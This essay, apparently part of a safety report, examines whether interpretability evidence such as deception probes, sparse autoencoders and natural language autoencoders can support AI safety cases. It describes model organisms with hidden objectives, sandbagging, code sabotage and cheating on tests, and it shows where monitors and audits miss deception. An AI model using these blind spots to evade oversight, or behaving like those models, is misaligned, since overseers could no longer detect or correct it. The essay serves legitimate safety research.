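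## Does the finding describe the model or the method?

Analysts who agree on a finding may only be agreeing about what their method produces. They can check this by applying the method to something that cannot contain what they are looking for. Neuroscientists did this in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time picked out places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

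*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for the equivalent result in AI, where a full analysis of a network with no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. The network usually has random weights and has learned nothing, so it serves as a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In one demonstration, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, an early language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe trained on the activations could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. The network could not understand the reviews, but it still turned each word into a consistent pattern of numbers. Positive reviews use words like "wonderful" more often, so the probe could probably learn the patterns those words produced.

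Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give similar results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained versions of them. For some versions they redrew the weights at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights, and for another they used each model's weights from before training. As a control, they also replaced each occurrence of a word in the trained model's input with new random noise.

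A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE and used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In many settings, the labels for the untrained networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and untrained networks narrowed as the models grew, which counts against relying on the scores for a frontier model.

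The labels were often accurate, but the features were simple. In the untrained networks, a feature typically responded to one word, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the later layers of the trained networks, features responded to a wider variety of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not prove that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, though they may have. In a safety case, a feature with the well-tested label "weapons" might therefore respond to a few words in the prompt and carry no information about the model's plans.

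*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. It fixed parts of the SAE at their random starting values, or let them change only a little, and trained the rest. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model's behaviour. This is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the most lenient version only required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which leaves considerable room for learning.

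Their other experiment is harder to explain away. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and tried four SAE designs. All four reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered good. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. SAEs seem most likely to miss rare features, such as the signs of harmful intent in Grosse's sketch.

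Interventions might seem to offer better protection, because they test what happens when a researcher changes something. Causal abstraction, a demanding kind of intervention study, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In the task from Mahale's study, for example, a model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. One possible algorithm records the order of the names and uses that record to choose the answer. Researchers look for the part of the activations that stores the record, copy it from one sentence into another, and check whether the model switches to the answer the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

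The note may be spread across many neurons, so researchers apply a function that transforms the activations, swap part of the result, and reverse the function. They usually restrict themselves to linear functions, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, removing this restriction lets researchers match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

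They also ran experiments on networks that could not do the task at all. With a flexible enough function, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task with the names in untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They reached over 80 per cent on a simpler task with a small untrained network. A researcher would have credited this accuracy to the network, but it came from the function.

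Linear functions did not produce this illusion. In the largest Pythia model, they came close to perfect accuracy only after training, at about the point where the model could do the task. Restricting the analysis to linear functions is therefore a safeguard, though it may miss whatever the model stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof shows only that a suitable function exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. One of the three algorithms they tried on the small network never got much above 50 per cent accuracy.

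### Four ways for a finding to fail

Random networks expose some kinds of error better than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four, and each could affect a safety case:

- Estimation error comes from limited data, arbitrary settings or uncorrected multiple tests. If a developer checks 10,000 SAE features for a correlation with deception and accepts any result at the 5 per cent level, about 500 features will qualify even if none has anything to do with deception.
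- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A team might look for a single direction that represents harmful intent when the model represents it in some more complicated way.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. Two circuits might each account for a model's refusals in testing, and only one of them might predict what happens when a user tries to get round the refusal.
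- A mismatch between measurement and claim arises when the researcher measures one thing and reports another. A developer might show that a probe can separate honest from deceptive answers and report that the model knows when it is deceiving someone.

Ordinary statistical practice can deal with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. Neither settles which of several well-fitting explanations is right.

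### The test against random networks

Suppose a deception probe scores 0.80 on the real model. The developer makes *B* copies of the model with random weights, runs the same conversations through each, and trains and scores a probe on each copy in the same way. The test then gives

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real model) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them reaches 0.80, and 2/21, or about 0.095, if one does. The formula counts the real model as one of 21 networks. If training had made no difference to the score, each network would be equally likely to score highest, so the real model would come first by chance one time in 21. The lowest possible *p* is therefore about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

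For each random network, the developer has to repeat every choice that went into the original result. If it tried a probe at each of 32 layers of the real model and reported the best one, it has to do the same for each random network. Otherwise it is comparing the best of 32 scores from the real model with a single score from each random network.

The test can change how a result should be interpreted. When the researchers applied it to the film reviews, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none of their results was statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks. On a part-of-speech task, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contained the information, but much of it was already present in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer.

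A third experiment used a small Pythia model and tested whether a probe could read the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. This time the researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers clearly passed the test, so the model seems to build some representation of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Randomising the whole network would instead have measured what training as a whole contributed, so a developer needs to say which weights it randomised.

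The compute required is a weak reason to skip the test on a probe, since no one has to retrain the model. The test takes more compute for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train an SAE for a single layer of a two-billion-parameter model, so training 20 on the same processor would take about ten days.

Passing the test shows that the score would be unusual for a random network, but not what the probe has learned, because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways unrelated to deception. A probe that recognises fiction, for example, will probably beat every random network, since a trained model represents fiction and a random one does not. Failing the test is also inconclusive, particularly with few examples, because the test may miss a small but real difference.

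### What has a deception probe learned?

Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*Rift* (2026) acknowledges that its probe for detecting lies may have learned to tell two kinds of prompt apart instead. The researchers collected true and false answers from a small model about geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each subject. Every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. They trained the probe on one subject and tested it on the other two. This checked whether the probe worked across subjects, but it could not reveal whether the probe was relying on the prompt format, because every subject used the same two formats.

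The wording of replies can mislead in the same way. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) studies lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that earlier tests showed it could answer. Of the 139 lies that Llama-3.3-70B told in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scored 0.9 on this dataset would sound impressive but might add nothing to that check.

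To control for wording, they compared only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama was lying in 78 of these and telling the truth in 112. They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies to see how well a direction could do by chance. They built the first directions they tried from role-play, subtracting the model's average activations when playing honest characters from its average when playing deceptive ones. On Llama and Qwen, the three main directions of this kind did no better than random ones. On Gemma they reached the edge of the random range, and on Mistral one of them exceeded it.

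A different approach did better. The researchers gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, followed each with the same scripted denial, and took the difference in activations. This "knowledge direction" separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. So on some models, the activations contain information about these lies that the text of the reply does not. However, the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, and the direction may partly reflect that difference.

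Comparing a direction with random directions in the same trained model tests whether that particular direction is special. Random networks cannot test this, but they can test whether training mattered. A developer that claims its probe reads deception from the model's activations should be able to pass both tests, and should also show that the probe detects deception better than a reader could from the words alone.

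### Carrying over to new settings

A developer that wants to use the probe as a monitor is also claiming that it will work on conversations unlike those in its training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using only deception in role-play, and tested it on three other kinds of deception. For comparison, they also trained probes directly on each of those three kinds.

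| Kind of deception | AUROC of the role-play probe | AUROC after training on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by a lie about insider trading | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Concealing insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The comparison shows that the information was available in the activations each time, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that worked for role-play and did not carry over to the other settings. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model examine the main patterns of variation in the role-play data and select those that seemed to capture deception in general. A new probe limited to these patterns scored 0.881 on the concealed trading, but only 0.662 on deliberate underperformance, a behaviour that safety cases particularly need to rule out.

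The probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) were perfect or nearly perfect on examples like their training data. On two new datasets combined, the best probe scored 0.722. All but one of the probes scored above 0.95 on one dataset, but none scored above 0.706 on the other, which used role-play. In the easier dataset, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were word for word the same, and only the instructions to the model differed. In the role-play dataset, the deception was in the answers themselves.

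Larger models may help. An earlier probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, scored 0.964 on the same role-play data with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. But with that same model, Al Zami and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.12 on the denials of knowledge, using a standard probe from the benchmark that supplied them. This means the probe ranks the honest answer as more deceptive in 88 per cent of pairs. When the researchers trained the same type of probe on the middle layer, it ranked the answers well but still flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's alarm threshold.

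A good result on one kind of deception is weak evidence about another, and an average over several kinds can hide a complete failure on one of them. A developer should leave whole kinds of deception out of training, test on them, and report each result separately. The developer would still have to guess about kinds that nobody has thought to test.

### Naming the causal quantity in advance

None of these scores shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer, a probe shows that the chance of a lie differs depending on *h*:

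P(lie | *h*) ≠ P(lie)

A claim about cause concerns what happens when a researcher sets the activations to some other value *h′*, which statisticians write as

P(lie | do(*h* := *h′*))

A probe can predict lies even when the activations it reads don't cause them. As in the earlier example of refusals, something else may cause both the lies and the activations.

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers name the exact quantity they want to know, which statisticians call the estimand, and check that their experiment can measure it. Researchers should also specify which interventions they mean and which rival explanations the evidence would not rule out. For a deception probe, the quantity might be the average change in the share of false answers across 2,000 stated prompts when researchers subtract the probe's direction at layer 40. A developer that committed to this quantity beforehand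 could not find that a probe separates false answers from true ones and then describe the result as the model's "deception mechanism".

Such slippage seems to be common. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the type of evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They call these potential gaps, because a word like "encodes" has a causal meaning for some readers and not for others. That ambiguity is a problem in a release decision, since the reader may well take the stronger meaning.

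Steering can provide causal evidence. In a small test by Al Zami and colleagues, steering with the role-play direction made a model disclose a hidden fact less often. This shows that the direction can influence disclosure, but the direction may combine several things, such as secrecy, caution and a general reluctance to answer. Interpreting the result requires a comparison with unrelated directions, as it does for Anthropic's realism steering.

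### Can a method be useful without a true explanation?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask whether interpretability methods meet three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible, as they use the word, if the same mechanism turns up across runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it tells researchers what will happen under new conditions. They rate four families of methods:

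| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show the words a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. These ratings are judgements in a position paper, not measurements, and the "yes" for probes on reproducibility is hard to reconcile with how poorly deception probes generalize. That rating would be fair if reproducibility meant only that a second team could retrain the probe on the same data and get the same result.

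Some researchers think this is the wrong test. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, which they attribute to Nanda and others in 2025, that researchers should choose tasks that stand in for the real goal and judge a method by its success on them, whether or not it accurately describes the model's internals. This view seems right but incomplete. A monitor needs to predict deception, and demanding a complete causal explanation first could keep a useful safeguard from being used.

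Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if whatever produced it will also be present in the real setting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness, like a test of an explanation, needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty. It also needs a comparison with simpler methods. On the benchmark that Al Zami and colleagues used, the strongest detector overall was a language model that only read the transcripts. It could not detect false denials of knowledge, because nothing in the text shows that they are false. Evidence from activations would be most valuable for lies of that kind, but the standard probe did worse than guessing on them.

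A developer that takes the pragmatic view has to retest its probe on known examples of deception whenever the model, the users or the prompts change. Because the developer doesn't know why the probe works, it has little basis for predicting which of these changes will make the probe fail.

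## What does it show when interpretability finds nothing wrong?

A developer that runs a deception probe on a new model hopes to find nothing. Safety cases mostly need such negative findings, but a clean result can mean either that the model lacks the flaw or that the search missed it. How much the result should reassure a reviewer depends on the search's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it detects.

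### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers think a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal, and that the search raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal and 900 are sound, and the search clears 855 of the sound ones. If its sensitivity is 90 per cent, it also clears 10 models with hidden goals, which make up about 1.2 per cent of the 865 cleared models. If its sensitivity is 50 per cent, it clears 50 models with hidden goals, and their share rises to about 5.5 per cent of the 905 cleared.

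For a prior probability *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the formula is

P(flaw | clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If a search flags flawed models no more often than sound ones, finding nothing leaves a 10 per cent prior chance of a flaw unchanged, however much work went into the search.

Nobody knows the right prior for a frontier model, but reviewers with different priors can use the same result. A clean search multiplies each reviewer's odds of a flaw by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). In the example, this factor is about 0.11 at 90 per cent sensitivity and 0.53 at 50 per cent. Reviewers need both *s* and *f* to calculate it.

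A second clean search helps if it would probably catch what the first one missed. Two clean searches with 50 per cent sensitivity and independent errors would reduce the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. If both searches miss the same flaws, the chance stays at roughly 5.5 per cent, the level after the first search.

These rates apply to whole models, and a probe that checks single conversations needs a separate calculation. Suppose a probe catches two in ten deceptive conversations and flags none of the 5,000 conversations it checks. If 0.3 per cent of them were deceptive, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one. This calculation assumes that the probe misses lies at random. If it catches clumsy lies but misses all the subtle ones, the model could lie subtly in every conversation and the probe would flag none of them, however many it checked.

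### Blind tests on models with planted flaws

Researchers usually measure sensitivity on model organisms, models they deliberately train to have a particular flaw. In an auditing game, one team plants the flaw and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, even when the system was wrong to reward it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found this hidden objective.

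That is encouraging for audits as a whole, but less so for interpretability. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that earlier successes on this model depended on access to its training data, which included documents describing the scoring system's supposed biases. Interpretability tools had helped auditors trace the model's odd behaviour back to those documents. If a flaw arose by accident, the training data may contain no such documents.

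In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the game harder by adding decoys. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a capability test. The investigators received five models, two that were sandbagging and three decoys that had harmless oddities. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, they had classified only one of the five correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and mislabelled all three decoys as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

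The probes did better than reading transcripts, because they pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests. They also raised false alarms on sound models, and the investigators had trouble telling when to trust them. Taylor and colleagues think detection rates can't be estimated from one team of investigators and ten models, including those from a practice game. Earlier games had no decoys, so a team that suspected every model would not have been penalized.

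AuditBench runs more trials by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for one country's interests, and does not admit it when asked. The agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

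With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box tool that used only the model's inputs and outputs, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered activations helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. In the group where they helped most, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference in another group, and the agent did slightly worse with them in the remaining two.

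The agent often failed to use good evidence. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions in one of them, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. AuditBench therefore measures the sensitivity of the tool and the investigator together, and a developer can't assume that its own staff or agents would match it. AuditBench also can't measure the false-alarm rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always has to guess.

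### The newest tests

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produced a clearer benefit. An NLA consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, in the hope that the description will convey what the activation represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent the model from Marks and colleagues' game, this time without access to the model's training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents with an NLA identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

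This is a large improvement, but a clean result would still not be very reassuring. With the prior and false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a clean result from a search with 15 per cent sensitivity lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to 9.0 per cent. The test was strict because the agent had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour, and an audit that only had to detect that something was wrong would probably do better. Still, an NLA may be much more useful for investigating a suspected flaw than for clearing a model.

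The choice of layer also mattered. When NLAs were trained on activations from just before the middle of the model, their output included the model's interest in the scoring system. When they were trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model, their output included some of its specific biases but not the motive that connected them. An auditor who used only the later layer could have reported in good faith that there was no sign of the motive.

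Anthropic has also tested its own alignment audits on deliberately misaligned models, and describes every exercise before the latest as a success. The detailed results are more mixed:

- The automated audit found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had written into the instructions of an older Claude model.
- It rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than their normal counterparts. A brief manual review found highly concerning behaviour in all four, but also some concerning behaviour in the normal versions.
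- A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, without flagging two sound ones.

Finding three out of three flawed models does not establish that a method is highly sensitive, because a method with a sensitivity of only 37 per cent would find all three about one time in 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method's sensitivity is at least 90 per cent, a developer would have to detect 29 flawed models in a row.

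In the latest exercise, as Anthropic disclosed in its Mythos Preview report, the audit failed to find that the model inserted flaws into code. The model did this only in circumstances that the audit did not reproduce, but Anthropic's monitoring detected it. The company says audits provide less evidence about misbehaviour confined to narrow circumstances, where it relies more on monitoring and on watching the model do real work.

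These exercises tested audits that drew heavily on the models' behaviour, so they do not show how sensitive the steering experiment on evaluation awareness was.

### Positive controls inside a model

A developer can also use a positive control, like those in the dispute over bisphenol A, to test a single measurement without building a flawed model. In interpretability, the known positive can be a concept that the model certainly represents or a signal that researchers add to the data.

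*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case where this check failed. The measurement was meant to show whether a given direction, such as the one for refusal, lies in the part of the model's activations that represents moral content. At the position where the model decides whether to refuse, directions known to represent moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions could score as high as 0.557. A low score at that position was therefore no evidence that moral content was absent, because the measurement could not have detected it.

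The same control can also work in one part of a model and fail in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether removing a direction tied to a concept worsened a model's predictions about that concept. The test detected the known directions in 100 per cent of cases at one layer of a small Pythia model and 79 per cent at another. At two layers of a larger model, it detected them in 55 and 7 per cent of cases.

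At the worst of those layers, the control itself was faulty. Removing the direction usually harmed predictions about the concept less than it harmed other predictions. The researchers therefore used the control only at the two layers where it worked as intended. That was reasonable, but a developer that does the same can't claim a clean result for the layers it leaves out.

Researchers can also find the weakest signal that a test would detect. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did this for a test of whether certain measurements of a neural network carry information that conventional ones lack. The researchers added a known signal at increasing strengths and reran the whole analysis each time. The analysis missed the signal at half a unit and detected it at one unit. On a common scale, the real data scored 0.092 and the detection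 threshold was 0.710, so the negative result could rule out a strong effect but not a weak one, and only for the kind of signal they had added.

### Looking in the right places

A sensitive method can still miss a flaw if it covers too little of the model's activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness by applying an NLA to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript. In one scenario, the search failed an accidental positive control, because the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it. The written remarks were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, and the NLA's descriptions showed no sign of awareness even at the tokens next to them.

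Suppose a sign of deception appears at 20 of the 3,000 tokens in a response. A random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of those 20 only about 28 per cent of the time.

Explaining every token takes a lot of work, which a good rule for choosing tokens can reduce. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied 4.7 million explanations and found that chat structure was usually a better guide to useful tokens than signals from the model's computation. On three of four datasets, explaining 5 per cent of positions achieved nearly the same success rate as explaining all of them. This did not hold on the fourth, which is a reason to test a sampling rule on the particular hazard before relying on it.

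Averaging activations over a long passage also saves money, but it can make evidence either easier or harder to find. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on questions with known answers in an eight-billion-parameter model. When the model was keeping a secret word, the word showed up mainly at the start of its reply, so averaging diluted it. When the model had invented a fact, signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the averaging window became longer than the passage.

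They also found that training an NLA for longer could make it worse for auditing. It kept getting better at rebuilding activations, but its descriptions became less informative about, for example, the period in which a text was written. Some information may not help with rebuilding, so training does little to keep it in the descriptions. A developer that updates its NLA therefore needs to measure sensitivity again, even if its training score has improved.

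### From planted flaws to natural ones

All these tests use flaws or signals that researchers planted or already knew about. A safety case needs to cover flaws that arose by accident and went unnoticed, and it is unclear whether those are easier or harder to find.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely. But planted flaws may also be harder to find when, as in Taylor and colleagues' study, models are trained specifically to defeat investigators. A model that came to sandbag by accident might reveal it in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt to resist the investigation.

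The training can also damage the model in ways that distort the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models with a planted decision rule. The models had become worse at conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. The researchers then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. The logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. In another set of models, training on documents about the behaviour left conspicuous traces in the activations. A badly made model organism can therefore make a tool look either worse or better than it is.

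Wang and colleagues propose checking each model organism before using it. The model should show the planted behaviour when it is supposed to and not otherwise, keep the original model's abilities, and have natural-looking reasoning and activations. These checks remove some artificial clues, but passing them does not prove that natural flaws look the same.

Developers can also plant flaws in different ways and report the results for each method separately. Averaged over all tools, the success rate on AuditBench was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Using those rates as the sensitivity in the earlier example, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would be 5.4 and 8.3 per cent, respectively. Since nobody knows which group is more like a future frontier model, a cautious reviewer would use the lower sensitivity.

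A more direct test uses natural flaws that developers have already found and fixed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a likely non-native English speaker, which led Anthropic to faulty training data. This is good evidence that an NLA can help explain a natural flaw, but the researchers already knew something was wrong. A developer could give old versions of its models to investigators who don't know about the misbehaviour and see how often they find it. The result would probably still be too optimistic, because the test could include only flaws that somebody had noticed.

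### Nanda's argument and the replies

Better tests may show that interpretability has low sensitivity without showing how to raise it. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) doubts that human researchers will ever make it reliable enough to clear a very powerful model. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to be more hopeful.

Nanda thinks interpretability has flaws as serious as those of behavioural tests. The argument for trusting it more is that a deceptive model can produce whatever text people want to read, but its internal processes would be much harder to fake. Nanda thinks this overlooks the technical limits of interpretability. The tools make errors when they reconstruct activations, and a network can store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. More generally, Nanda thinks nobody should expect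 to be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

Commenters discussed how anyone could prove that a model has no circuit for deception, since researchers who find none may have missed it. One suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever was hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for closer to 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they address. Another concern was that the supposedly understood part could carry hidden information.

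A stronger reply is that companies train a model's outputs heavily to seem friendly, so its internals may be more reliable evidence. Nanda agreed in principle. Another commenter pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, no one can tell them apart by behaviour alone. These are good reasons to look inside a model, but a search there might still miss the flaw.

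One commenter suggests a lower standard for interpretability, under which researchers need to know only whether deception is high and rising from one generation of models to the next, or low and falling. They could meet this standard without finding every deceptive circuit, but their method's sensitivity would have to stay about the same across generations. If newer models are harder to interpret, measured deception could fall while real deception rises.

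Someone also cited probes that had detected deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. Nanda would be shocked if probes exceeded 99 per cent on unfamiliar material in new generations of models. Deception probes transfer poorly between settings and had low detection rates in 2026, which supports that doubt. But Nanda's argument is a forecast, and the essay makes an exception for what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

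Nanda still sees a role for interpretability. Its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests, and if so, combining the two would give more assurance than either alone, as with the two independent searches in the earlier example. In a talk later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's move towards work it can test on today's models. Nanda's standard for high reliability was demanding, perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. A method that falls far short of this can still be worth including in a safety case if the developer reports how often it fails.

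### What to report with a negative result

A developer that reports a clean search should include at least the following:

- **What it searched for.** "Deception" is too broad. The report should name the kinds of deception and say which ones the search did not address.
- **Coverage.** This means the model version, layers, token positions and conversations that the researchers examined, and how they chose them.
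- **Positive controls.** The researchers should run known examples through the same analysis at the same layers, and report how subtle those examples were and the weakest signal they detected.
- **Measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate.** The report should give both for each kind of flaw, with the number of models or conversations behind each figure. It should also say how the flaws arose, who investigated, which tools they had and how long they took.

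A reviewer can use the false-alarm rate to check whether the search was working. A probe that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations should flag about 50 out of 5,000. If it flags none, it may have stopped working, or the new conversations may differ from those the developer used to measure the false-alarm rate.

The wording of the conclusion matters too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a standard for claims about how models explain themselves. Under that standard, a negative result shows only that an effect is "not established", because a model may produce it through a pathway that nobody tested. A developer following that rule might write the following (the figures are invented for this example): "The probe flagged none of 5,000 conversations. In blind tests, it caught 62 of 100 conversations in which a model hid a mistake and 9 of 100 in which a model underperformed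 on purpose. It wrongly flagged 1 of 10,000 honest conversations. We have not established whether this model underperforms on purpose."

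## What should be recorded before a finding is relied on?

If a developer reports how often its probe detects deception, a reviewer needs the test conversations, the probe, the exact version of the model, and the number of other probes the developer tried in order to check the figure. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to keep some of this material, though not specifically for interpretability studies.

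### What European law asks for

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems include those for screening job applicants and those for judging creditworthiness. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks. The Act places extra duties on the most advanced of these models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". A company that builds a hiring tool on its own chatbot model could have both sets of duties.

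The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation. The list includes the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, its "general logic", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the testing procedures and data. It also includes test logs and test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign, much as a study director does under GLP.

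Annex IV does not name interpretability, but it requires providers to assess the technical measures that deployers, the organisations using the system, need to interpret its outputs. A provider could probably satisfy this by helping a bank's staff understand a credit score, without examining any activations. Mahale reads "general logic" as a place where a provider might document a circuit. That reading is possible, but the phrase appears among the design specifications, so a description of what the designers built may be enough.

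The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not require deployers to examine a model's internals, which few of them could do.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of either provision. It lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the Annex IV documentation, and it postpones the documentation duty to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use the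 Article 86 right before those rules apply.

For the most advanced general-purpose models, most of the detail is in a code of practice that companies can follow voluntarily to comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires model evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity.** The results are accurate in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. A company might show this with large samples, adequate statistical power, controls for confounding variables, and repeated runs under varied conditions.
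- **External validity.** The results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility.** Other researchers could get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

Analytic robustness and sensitivity would both fall under internal validity. But the chapter's ways of showing internal validity are only examples, so a company could claim to meet the requirement without measuring how much deception its probe misses.

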